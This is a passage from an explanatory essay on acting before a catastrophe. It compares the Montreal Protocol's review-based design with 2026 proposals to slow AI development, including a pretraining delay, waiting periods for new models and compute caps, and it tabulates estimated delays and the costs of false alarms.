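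Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. By then there was already a theory, but also real damage that people could survive and measure, so the treaty is only partly a case of acting before the disaster.

Negotiators borrowed the treaty's form from a European agreement on acid rain, in which countries first accepted general duties and added specific cuts later. The original protocol only halved the production of the main CFCs. But it allowed for trial and error by requiring its members to review the controls at least every four years in the light of new science, and in 1990 they agreed on a full phase-out.

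The treaty itself has since had some tests. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists can only use computer models to estimate what the world would have looked like without the treaty.

Luck helped too. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that industry might have used bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Because bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, he thought this could have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before anyone was ready to understand it.

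### Slowing AI to gain trials

Slower AI development could provide more trials before a failure becomes irreversible, if people used the extra time well. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a sequel to his September essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the sequel, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks.

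*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement, in which he wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of its models before going further. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public.

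The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimated the effect the next day. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. That is about one day gained for every two or three weeks of delay. The gain is so small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

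In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes that companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic is trying 14. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated the resulting delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The gain is limited because researchers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

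| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid AI-driven improvement of AI |

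The first three of these four results come from versions of the same group's model, and the last is a rough estimate from members of that group, so the four are not independent. Nobody has checked such a model against a real slowdown.

The length of a waiting period matters less than what people can learn during it. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, so a 14-day or even a 90-day wait could have ended long before anyone found it. A waiting period would be a better trial if evaluators had to complete a defined set of searches and tests before it could end.

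That would resemble the rules for recombinant DNA, which regulators relaxed only as results came in. But it requires tests that can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods could. Lifland prefers limits on computing power to rules that block a model until its safeguards are good enough. An auditor can measure how much computing power a company uses without judging whether its models have good aims, though the limit will be too strict for some models and too loose for others.

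Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how long a slowdown needs to be. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that AI's benefits are large.

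### What a false alarm costs

Precautions against a catastrophe use resources even if the danger turns out to be ordinary. What people would lose in that case varies a good deal:

| Option | Cost if the threat proves ordinary |
|---|---|
| Keep existing institutions unchanged | Little beyond the usual cost |
| Contained trials | Slower research and unnecessary equipment |
| Different rules in different places | Extra paperwork, and worse rules for some people |
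| Reports of near misses | Staff time and some embarrassment |
| Asteroid search and deflection tests | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Restrictions like those on CFCs | The cost of developing and using substitutes |
| Slower AI development | Later benefits, and a smaller lead over rivals |
| A long ban on AI development | Much later benefits, and few trials of stronger models |

Money spent on one danger is not available for another. Morone and Woodhouse cite estimates that one safety device for nuclear reactors cost $3 billion for each life it saved, while highway safety programmes saved a life for $140,000. The money spent to save one life at a reactor could have saved about 21,000 on the roads. The comparison is fair if reactor accidents are as limited as the estimates assume, but it understates the device's value if accidents could be much worse.

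A rough calculation for AI shows how much depends on that. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 1 per cent of these deaths, postponing its benefits by a year would mean 600,000 more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1 in 13,000. If AI would prevent 10 per cent of deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than about 1 in 1,300.

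A delay that postpones AI's abilities by only two or three days sacrifices much less of their benefit, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify it. But nobody can yet measure how much any delay reduces the risk, and a delay could even increase the risk if a less careful developer took the lead.
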